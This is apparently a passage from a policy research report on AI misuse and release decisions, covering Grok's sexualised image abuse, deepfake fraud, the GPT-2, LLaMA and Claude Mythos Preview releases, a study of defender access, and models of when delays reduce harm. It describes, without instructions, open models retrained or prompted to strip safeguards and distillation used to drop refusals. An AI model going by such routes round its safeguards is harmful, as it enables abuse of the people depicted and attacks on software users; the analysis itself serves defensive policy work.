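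Motive also matters, because someone who wants to humiliate a former partner, or wants sexual pictures of a particular person, doesn't compare returns as a work-averse attacker does. Fontana and colleagues found that 85.9% of the abusive conversations targeted a single person. The IWF's analysts report that users of child abuse forums are delighted by each new AI tool, whereas Dupont and colleagues found scepticism among hackers.

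All of this was also true of the undressing apps, but they did not produce millions of pictures in nine days. Fontana and colleagues explain the difference by the number of separate steps. A harasser used to have to find a tool, supply a picture, make the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, one public request did all four. Some abuse starts almost at once because the motive is personal and no accomplices are needed, but how many people join in depends on how many steps it takes.

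Studies of cybercrime forums would have missed most of this misuse, because few of the people who used Grok to digitally undress strangers had any reason to visit a hacking forum. Hughes and colleagues found a steady level of discussion about image generation on these forums, which changed little when new models were released.

### Open weights and hosted services

X took about 10 days to make its first change to Grok, but no company can change the copies of Stable Diffusion and its variants that people have already downloaded. A 2025 study at Anglia Ruskin University, cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that communities of child abusers were retraining open models partly to get around their built-in restrictions.

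A hosted service, by contrast, is dangerous because it reaches so many people at once. Grok became available to everyone on X on the same day, and using it required no download, suitable computer or practice. By the time X imposed its first limit, the 1.8 million pictures were already public. Victims cannot count on the platform to remove such pictures. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images got them removed quickly.

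| | Open image models | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of mass misuse | About two years for variants that depict real people | Days |
| Who could misuse it at first | People with some skill and a suitable computer | Any user |
| Time to the first effective limit | None possible on downloaded copies | About 10 days |
| Abuse after the limit | Continues on private computers | About 3% of sampled public image conversations, plus private use |

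Most of the harm on X came early and could have been avoided before launch. Fedorczyk points out in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, a commentary from Oxford, that users needed no clever attack to produce these pictures and simply asked for them. xAI, which makes Grok, had also introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content the previous August. Grok is thus more a case of weak safeguards than of safeguards that failed, and it provides little evidence of how long a determined effort to prevent such pictures would have worked.

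Substitutes for Grok's image editor were available throughout. Researchers had studied 20 undressing websites and 29 apps before it came out, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, quoting a post that promoted such a tool. Yet people who could have used those tools in November did not make millions of pictures with them. A tool that takes some searching, payment or courage to use is a much weaker substitute for one built into an app that people already have open. For this kind of harm, a safeguard can be worthwhile even when a motivated person can easily get round it.

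Laws have had mixed results so far. The UK has made it an offence to possess or supply an image generator designed to make child abuse material. In the United States, a study cited by Fontana and colleagues found that a new law against non-consensual synthetic images did not reduce activity on three forums where users produced them.

### What a dollar an image says about safeguards

In the second quarter of 2023, a seller advertised fake nudes at $1 for one picture, $8 for 10, $40 for 50 and $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues, who recorded the advert in their forum study, take the existence and apparent popularity of such services as a sign that safeguards were working. Nobody would pay for these pictures if anyone could get them from a free chatbot. On that reading, avoiding the safeguards was worth roughly a dollar a picture to a buyer.

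The price partly reflects the value of the safeguards, but it also covers the seller's computing, time and profit, which makes the safeguards look more valuable than they were. It leaves out the buyer's effort to find the forum and the risks of trusting a criminal with a payment and being blackmailed. The seller claimed to have built the AI with three partners, but it was probably an open model. If so, buyers paid partly because they could not run one themselves, and not only because hosted models refused their requests.

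Competition also makes price a poor measure of the skill barrier. A low price shows that the work was easy for the seller, but the buyer may still have lacked the skill to do it, just as a locksmith may charge little to open a door that the customer could never have opened. The advert does suggest that by mid-2023 a person without any skill could get past that barrier for a dollar. It does not prove that the seller delivered, and one advert cannot show how many people were buying.

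Grok provides a rough test of whether such a small barrier matters. Users of its image editor didn't have to pay, search for a seller or deal with a criminal, and they made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. At the forum seller's bulk rate of 80 cents, those images would have cost about $1.4 million, and it is hard to believe that the same people would have paid that. When X put image generation behind a subscription, the volume dropped sharply. A subscription also ties requests to a payment card, so fear of being identified may have contributed as much as the cost. An audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, criticised the paywall for making money from the feature without addressing the risk.

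Small obstacles therefore seem to prevent a lot of casual abuse, even when the price is only a dollar. They do much less to stop people determined enough to search for the pictures, including those who trade in child abuse imagery. By 2025 the IWF was finding subscription sites that let customers generate such images themselves.

The price series that Hughes and colleagues propose would be hard to interpret, since a fall could mean either that hosted models had become easier to misuse or that open models had become easier to run. Comparing prices for images that open models make well with prices for images that only the best hosted models can make would help distinguish these explanations.

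### Why deepfake fraud has been slower

Fraudsters can use the same models to imitate a company director on a video call or a relative on the phone. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in this on the forums, but the posts about deepfakes in commercial fraud were largely speculative, and many just discussed news reports. They saw no real discussion of anyone succeeding. The FBI's total for losses to AI-enabled fraud does not show how much of the losses came from cloned voices and faked videos.

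Fraud faces obstacles that image abuse does not. The fraudster has to convince a particular person, often live and while that person asks questions, and a more realistic fake voice helps with this. It does not help with the later stages, when the victim has to send money and the fraudster has to collect it before a bank intervenes.

Existing methods were also good enough for many fraudsters. People who sell fake sexual chats or run romance scams had used packs of ready-made pictures and videos for years, so generated ones offered a limited advantage. Forum users thought the spread of AI was making victims more suspicious, and some concluded that real human contact was becoming more valuable. In late 2023, one user estimated that if 5,000 members copied a popular scheme for making money from an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

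Forum posts may not show some of the faster cases. Hughes and colleagues suspect that serious deepfake fraud is confined to more professional operations, which could have adopted voice and video models early without leaving much trace there.

One user's account from early 2025 shows how a smaller operator can adopt these models. The user sold sexual content using a false face, starting with simple deepfakes and spending the income on a better computer and software. By then the user was answering customers in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on live video as someone else. The business grew from its own profits, as Anderson and colleagues would expect of a criminal start-up, so each improvement had to wait until the last one had earned enough to pay for it.

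## What happened when models were withheld or released in stages

X gave Grok's image editor to all of its users at once. Other developers have held models back, and their decisions can serve as rough natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than researchers determine who gets something. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers in 2023, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in 2026. It is hard to estimate what malicious users would have done if the developers had published these models immediately.

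### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the malicious uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. So in February it released only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

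| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It was withholding the full model for fear of deception and abuse on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

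From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with outside researchers. In August it described a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped choose the GPT-2 articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and got it to produce propaganda. Extremists could therefore have misused the model, but the study did not find any who had.

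OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. But people write far more text than GPT-2 did, so even a small error rate could lead a detector to flag more human posts than machine-written ones. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts and also flag 495 written by people. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, so nine months of preparation did not give defenders a reliable filter.

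When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or cases of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. If offenders take two years on average to start misusing a dangerous model, even monitors that catch every incident have about a 69% chance of seeing none in the first nine months. Each of the first three versions of GPT-2 had been public for only about three months when OpenAI released the next.

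### Two students rebuild the withheld model

Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the largest model and published the weights of their version in August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and before OpenAI released the original. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the students had no experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of a similar model, Grover, and used computing power that would have cost about $50,000. They argued that many others could do the same, and that language models were the best tool for detecting text written by language models.

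From then on, anyone could download a model much like the one OpenAI was withholding. Cybercriminals showed little interest that autumn or for years afterwards. Users of the fraud forum Dread mentioned AI less than twice a month before ChatGPT came out, and criminal chatbots such as WormGPT went on sale only in 2023. Publishing the full GPT-2 in February would therefore probably have led to little extra crime. A state could have used the model for propaganda unnoticed, but it could also have trained its own.

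OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute that helped develop Grover, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The trial showed that a developer could plan and complete a staged release, but it was a poor test of whether stages reduce harm, because few people seem to have wanted to misuse the model.

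### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. On March 3, about a week after the first requests, someone posted a copy on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Stability AI had lost control of Stable Diffusion's weights almost as quickly. Research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years, as Solaiman points out, so a leak this early leaves almost no time for it.

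The LLaMA leak is a test of what happens when a restriction fails. In June 2023, three months after the leak, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the danger of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Hawley's office published the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators had every reason to cite the worst misuse they knew of, but they named two cases, neither of which was a confirmed crime. LLaMA had been used to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, because it gave false and troubling answers. The senators also pointed out that LLaMA would write a fraudulent plea for money that ChatGPT refused to write, which shows that LLaMA lacked safeguards but not that fraudsters were using it.

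Later uses of Llama models are hard to connect to the leak. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the army's main research academy, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. They described it in a paper in June 2024, more than a year after the leak. By then Meta was releasing Llama models publicly, so the researchers did not need a leaked copy.

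In January 2026 the security company SentinelOne described publicly accessible computers running open models. SecurityWeek reported that Llama models were the most common and that at least 201 of the computers used instructions that removed the safeguards. Carrier Management (2026) reported that possible illicit uses included hacking, harassment, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. These findings show that an offender could easily find an unguarded model by 2026, but they don't trace any crimes to the 2023 file.

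If Meta had kept LLaMA secure, offenders would still have had other models. WormGPT's developer said that it ran on GPT-J, which had been public since 2021, and other sellers passed their customers' requests to ChatGPT. Keeping LLaMA secure would therefore probably have prevented little crime in 2023. This conclusion is less certain for LLaMA than for GPT-2, because people can run a downloaded model in private, where Meta could not monitor them.

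### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a stronger case for withholding Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model could also write working exploits, so releasing it might have given them to attackers before anyone had fixed the flaws.

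Project Glasswing gave the model to Anthropic's 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and on June 2 Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

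Most of the world's defenders did not get access. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia, and independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software had to use weaker public models. Partners initially had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic later let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. ITPro adds that some people saw Anthropic's caution as partly marketing.

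Anthropic depended on the security of every one of the roughly 200 organisations in the programme. Criminals look for such access; the Russian-speaking attacker, for example, tried to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

### More flaws than people could fix

Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

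| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed by people as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the model's reports that people checked, 91% described a real flaw. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced patches. Anthropic still described the low number as a sign of a real problem, because the model was adding work to an already overloaded system. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

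Computer owners also have more patches to install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual, and Microsoft expected its monthly total to keep growing for some time. Companies usually test a patch before they install it, so a larger batch takes more work or longer to install. Attackers can also learn from each published patch where the flaw was, which puts those who are slow to install it at greater risk.

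Defenders therefore needed a long head start. Suppose a partner found a flaw on April 7 and issued a patch two weeks later, the average time Anthropic gives. If organisations installed the patch at the pace Moody's found for flaws already under attack, a typical one would have installed it in mid-July. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, by June 12. The filters on that model mattered a great deal because much of the defenders' work had not yet reached users.

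### How the Glasswing study works

The best evidence on what the programme achieved is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk combined public records of 177,104 software flaws and compared companies that had Mythos Preview with those that did not.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups rather than their levels. Suppose companies with the model go from disclosing 10 flaws a month to 24, while companies without it go from 10 to 12. Disclosures grew by a factor of 2.4 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the model's estimated effect is a doubling (2.4 / 1.2). This estimate is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model.

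Mosk's equation is

log(1 + *N*) = *firm* + *month* + β × *access* + *error*.

*N* is the number of flaws disclosed in a company's products in a given month. The *firm* term accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the *month* term accounts for changes that affect all of them. *Access* is 1 for a Glasswing company once it joins and 0 otherwise. The main estimate of β is 0.784, which corresponds to about 2.2 times as many disclosures.

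| Companies compared with the 13 Glasswing firms | Period | Rise in disclosures | Main strength or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% | Never had access, but smaller and subject to different disclosure rules |
| The Chinese firms and 9 Russian ones | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% | The Russian firms add only 10 flaws |
| 26 large firms outside China | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40%, statistically borderline | More similar, but some may have gained access in June |

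The 40% figure does not necessarily contradict the larger one, because it covers only the first two months of the programme. The estimated effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those months and grew later. That growth may not be due to Mythos Preview alone, because from June Glasswing companies could also use Anthropic's newer models, which Chinese companies could not.

Two checks support the main result. Disclosures from the Glasswing companies were not growing faster than those from the Chinese companies before the Glasswing companies got the model, and a test using a launch date one year earlier showed no effect. The extra flaws were also serious, with disclosures of high-impact flaws rising about two and a half times.

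It is less clear how much of the rise Mythos Preview caused. Flaws credited to the companies' own teams went from about 4 to 32 a month per company, which is good evidence that the model helped. But these flaws account for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, even though independent researchers had no access to the model. Some of those outsiders may have been using better public models, or looking harder at companies that were in the news.

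Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They seem to have moved to software where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview. This shift may have spread some of the benefit to companies without access, although part of the decline in reports on Glasswing companies' code could continue an earlier trend.

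The study found no sign that companies became slower at fixing flaws, and for one stream of outside reports it can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's account of overloaded maintainers, because Mosk measured flaws that companies had already fixed and disclosed, which left out most of the backlog. The Glasswing companies disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while all partners together had found more than 10,000 by late May.

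### What happened to attacks

Giving defenders a head start is useful if it leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. Mosk dated each attack by its first public evidence, so some of the flaws counted as n-days may have been zero-days.

| Share of Glasswing companies' flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large firms outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked within a month of disclosure | Fell by 0.9 points from 1.4% | Fell by 0.6 points from 1.6%, not significant |
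| Attacked within three months | Fell by 0.8 points from 1.7%, not significant | Fell by 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Already under attack when disclosed (zero-days) | Fell by 0.8 points from 1.2% | Fell by 0.9 points from 1.4% |

The number of attacked flaws, whether zero-days or n-days, did not change significantly compared with the large firms outside China, so these falls do not show that defenders succeeded. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing companies disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If that number stays at 6.5 while monthly disclosures rise from 380 to 830, the exploited share falls from 1.7% to 0.8% without making anyone safer from attack.

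The study's abstract says that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. The detailed analysis concludes only that attackers were not using the extra flaws, not that the programme stopped attacks that would otherwise have happened. Any such benefit would take time to appear, because before April attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used that summer.

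Recorded attacks did not rise with disclosures, which is reassuring because more disclosures under the programme could have given attackers more to work with. Exploit code for the Glasswing companies' flaws did become public roughly in proportion to disclosures, and a standard forecasting system rated the new flaws as no less likely to be exploited than earlier ones. Perhaps attacks did not rise because attackers can handle only a limited number of flaws and choose the most profitable.

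These conclusions rest on few attacks. Only five of the Glasswing flaws from the months after the launch were n-days that attackers first exploited within 90 days, and the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Comparisons with China are especially uncertain, because attackers exploited only eight Chinese flaws in the sample within three months. Attacks on Chinese products also become known later, a median of 175 days after disclosure, while attacks on Glasswing products typically become known on the day of disclosure. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

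The study also compares companies that had Mythos Preview with companies that did not, while nearly all attackers presumably lacked it. It can therefore estimate the value of giving the model to defenders, but not the value of denying it to attackers. If Anthropic had published the model in April, defenders everywhere could have used it, but so could anyone who wanted to exploit unpatched flaws. No company published a comparable model without restrictions that month, so there is no unrestricted release to compare the decision with.

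### From restricted access to a public model

On June 2, Anthropic said it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Within ten days it had released Fable 5 to the public, relying on filters. Defenders had the capability for about three months before the public got a filtered version, counting from the partners' early use in March.

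Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer requests blocked. The Glasswing members are moving to one of these levels, Specialized Access. Anthropic has replaced a single list of partners with permanent gated access, alongside a public model with stronger safeguards.

Little misuse is known to have followed, and Anthropic's September threat report described no malicious hacking with the Fable or Mythos models. One summer is too short to tell whether this is because the filters work, adoption has been slow, or detection is poor.

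### How soon substitutes arrive

Withholding a model helps only until offenders can get something similar. How long that takes depends on whether the substitute is a leaked copy, a rival's hosted model or an open-weight model.

| Withheld model | What became available | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | A replica with public weights | About 6 months after the announcement |
| Stable Diffusion | The leaked weights | 12 days after the hosted release |
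| LLaMA | The leaked weights | About a week after requests opened |
| Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5, a weaker rival with safeguards | 16 days after the announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | An open-weight model of equal hacking ability | None among the Chinese models Mosk considered, up to September 2026 |

On ExploitBench, one test of how well a model turns software flaws into working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model in late May, scored 38.1. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, scored 21.4.

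AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November. But AISI cautioned that the estimate might not hold for jumps as large as April's, and Kimi K3 was still significantly behind in July. The typical gap is therefore a poor guide to how long open models will take to match an exceptional model that a developer withholds.

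A substitute model also only has to be good enough for the crime an attacker has in mind. The person who attacked 395 organisations starting on August 31 used a cheap open-weight model on two flaws that were already public. Withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented that campaign, although it may have prevented attacks on flaws that only a stronger model could find.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

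One way to build a substitute is distillation, which means sending the stronger model many requests, collecting its answers, and training another model to give similar ones. This does not require the stronger model's weights, and it can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The original's monitoring and account bans don't apply to the copy, and the copy's owner can leave out the refusals. In an early example, Alpaca's makers trained LLaMA on answers from one of OpenAI's models.

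Copiers cannot distil a model that only its developer can query. Under gated access, they would need a partner's account or a stolen key, and the developer can watch for unusually large numbers of requests. A public hosted model is much more exposed. Anthropic's September report included a case of illicit distillation from one of the Fable or Mythos models.

Filters can limit what a copier learns. If Fable 5 passes a hacking question to a weaker model, the copier gets the weaker model's answer and has to get Fable 5's level of hacking skill elsewhere. But the copier could still improve a model's general programming and reasoning, and Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from those general skills rather than special training.

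The gap of four to seven months does not measure how much distillation contributes, because open-weight developers also do their own research, read published papers and buy more computing power. A useful test would compare how quickly they match skills that public models display and skills that only gated models have. If they caught up quickly on the first and slowly on the second, that would suggest, though not conclusively, that they depend on access to answers from other companies' models. Developers tend to restrict the hardest skills, which would take longer to match anyway.

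### Forecasts of "months"

Several organisations predicted in 2026 that attackers would soon have much better models. On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. On June 23 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*).

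Anthropic's forecast has partly come true. By early December, just after the forecast period began, OpenAI had two models that could break into AISI's hardest simulated network. But the forecast was about "many other companies", and OpenAI is only one. It also limits unrestricted use of its hacking models to vetted users. The forecast period ends in June 2027.

The warning from the Five Eyes is harder to judge, because people can disagree about what counts as a specialised model. Google found an AI tool for turning patches into exploits in November, five months after the warning. MessiahGPT, which its seller advertised in August for ransomware and phishing, is a weaker example because nobody has verified what it can do. But the attack on 395 organisations began ten weeks after the warning and used a general-purpose model that anyone could download. The agencies were right that defenders had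 only months to prepare, even though the attacker did not need the kind of model they had warned about.

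## Calculating when a delay reduces harm

The value of a few months of preparation depends on how soon offenders would have used the AI model, when they will find a substitute, and what defenders do in the meantime. A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative, so it can show what makes a delay more or less useful, but it can't estimate the harm from any real release.

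### A simple model

Suppose a developer finishes an AI model at time 0. Attackers get it, or something equally good, at time *a*. After an adoption lag of *L* months, measured here to routine use, they start doing harm at a rate of

*v*₀ × exp(−*t*/τ) units a month,

where *t* is the number of months since time 0. *v*₀ is the rate they would manage against today's defences, and τ describes how slowly defences improve. After τ months, the rate has fallen to 37% of *v*₀.

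Adding up all the harm from month *a* + *L* onwards gives *v*₀ × τ × exp(−(*a* + *L*)/τ). If the developer releases the model immediately, *a* is 0. If the developer withholds it, *a* is *m*, the shorter of the delay and the time until a substitute arrives. Subtracting one total from the other gives

harm averted = *v*₀ × τ × exp(−*L*/τ) × (1 − exp(−*m*/τ)).

With *v*₀ = 100 units a month and τ = 12 months, the results are as follows:

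| Adoption lag (*L*) | Attackers' access delayed by (*m*) | Total harm with immediate release | Harm averted | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 1,200 units | 472 units | 39% |
| 24 months | 6 months | 162 units | 64 units | 39% |
| None | 1 month | 1,200 units | 96 units | 8% |

If offenders take two years to start exploiting a model, the benefit of a six-month delay falls from 472 units of harm averted to 64, because defences would have prevented most of the harm by then even without the delay. The delay averts the same share of harm in both cases, so a claim that it prevented 39% of misuse doesn't show how much harm was averted unless the total is also given. Without that two-year lag, a substitute model that arrives after one month limits the benefit to 96 units, even if the developer withholds the original for a year.

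The adoption lag matters much less when defences improve slowly. If τ is 60 months instead of 12, a six-month delay averts 571 units with no lag and 383 with a two-year lag. Slow adoption by offenders is therefore a good reason to release a model early only if defences will be much better by the time they start using it.

Offenders also differ in how quickly they find substitutes. Suppose that skilled groups would do 70 of the 100 units of harm a month and can find a substitute in one month, while opportunists would do the other 30 and have no substitute. With no adoption lag, a six-month delay averts 67 units of harm from the skilled groups and 142 from the opportunists. Opportunists therefore account for about two-thirds of the harm averted, even though they would do less than a third of the harm without a delay.

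### When defences improve only after release

The model assumes that defences start improving at time 0, whether or not anyone can use the new AI model. But some defenders may do nothing until the public release, because they haven't heard of the danger, don't believe in it or need the AI model to prepare. In that case, the harm rate depends on the time since release, *t* − *a*, and the total harm is *v*₀ × τ × exp(−*L*/τ) however long the delay. With no adoption lag, a six-month delay gives potential victims six more months of safety, but the same 1,200 units of harm follow.

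Reality probably lies between these cases. If defences improve during the delay at a quarter of their normal speed, a six-month delay with no lag averts 141 units instead of 472. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that Claude Mythos Preview and other new models have sped up finding flaws but not repairing them, which suggests that 141 may be closer for software.

Setting a deadline for a delay can help reduce harm. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled an authority that decides how long to keep a software flaw secret while the vendor decides how quickly to repair it. According to Landolt and colleagues' summary, the best deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make it hurry. The software industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. By the same logic, delaying an AI model's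 release with no end date may weaken the pressure on defenders to prepare.

### What a quiet trial proves

How far a quiet trial should reassure a developer depends on how likely it was to reveal misuse. Let *p* be the developer's estimate, before the trial, of the chance that serious misuse will eventually come. Let *d* be the chance that the trial would reveal such misuse if it is coming. If the trial reveals nothing, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives a new estimate of

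*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*).

If no one detects any misuse, a 50% estimate that misuse is occurring falls to 47% when misuse had a 10% chance of being detected, and to 9% when it had a 90% chance.

A trial reveals misuse only if someone attempts it and someone else notices. If 90% of dangerous models attract misuse during the trial but monitors notice only a third of those cases, the chance of detecting misuse of a dangerous model, *d*, is 30%. A trial with no detected misuse then lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 41%. Adding stages helps little when each is unlikely to reveal misuse. Three stages without detected misuse, each with an independent 10% chance of revealing it if the model is dangerous, lower the estimate from 50% to 42%.

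When offenders are slow to exploit a new model, testing its capabilities and defenders' readiness would be more informative than waiting for incidents.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing dangerous knowledge makes people safer. Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the ability to apply it. It helps defenders more if it brings in people to work on the problem, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread. The attackers who gain most are those who can use the research but could not produce it themselves.

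These conditions often favour publishing software flaws, at least after warning the vendor. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

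Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI more often resembles the locks. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful, and no software update can remove it. Software that detects fake voices might require monitoring private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

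In the delay model, weaknesses in social habits have a large τ. A delay can then avert a lot of harm even when offenders are slow, but it doesn't help defenders finish a repair, because no repair exists. The paper predates modern chatbots, and its argument fits voice cloning and sexual images better than hacking, where defenders can still patch. It also considers no benefits of openness other than security, so its argument alone is not enough to decide whether to publish.

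### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much risk a release adds to what closed models and older tools already allow. They call this the marginal risk. Their assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
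4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, they found only one complete analysis. They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented, because open models could learn to depict a particular person and defences were weak. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when they knew of no successful malicious use of an open model to find them, and models have since become far better at hacking. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still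 don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to using this approach to excuse a publication on the grounds that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose, in the delay model, that five developers finish similar AI models within a month of one another. Each can argue that withholding its own model delays attackers by at most a month and so averts at most 96 units. If all five waited six months, they would avert 472 units.

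Small additions to risk can also accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk in advance. If each of ten successive releases raises the harm from misuse 5% above its previous level, the total increase is 63%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially critical of comparing each open-weight release with the one before, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the accumulated risk proves too high.

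The two approaches suit different decisions. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer's decision will change, given what everyone else is doing. It is a poor basis for an industry standard or a law, because either can change what everyone else does. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits unforeseen risks and the downsides of not releasing a model.

### Falling costs and adaptation buffers

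Even if every developer agreed to wait, the cost of building a similar model would keep falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and in 2022 a company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a $100 million model would cost $10 million to reproduce after two years and $1 million after four.

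Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. The richest developers can also get better performance for the same spending, which they call the performance effect. Those developers are therefore likely to discover dangerous capabilities first, and may be able to use their stronger models to defend people against weaker ones.

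This defence weakens once a model is good enough for a task, because further improvement adds little and followers can catch up. Image generators that already make convincing fakes are a likely example. Some fields may also favour attackers so strongly that a better model doesn't help defenders. For instance, a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of such capabilities.

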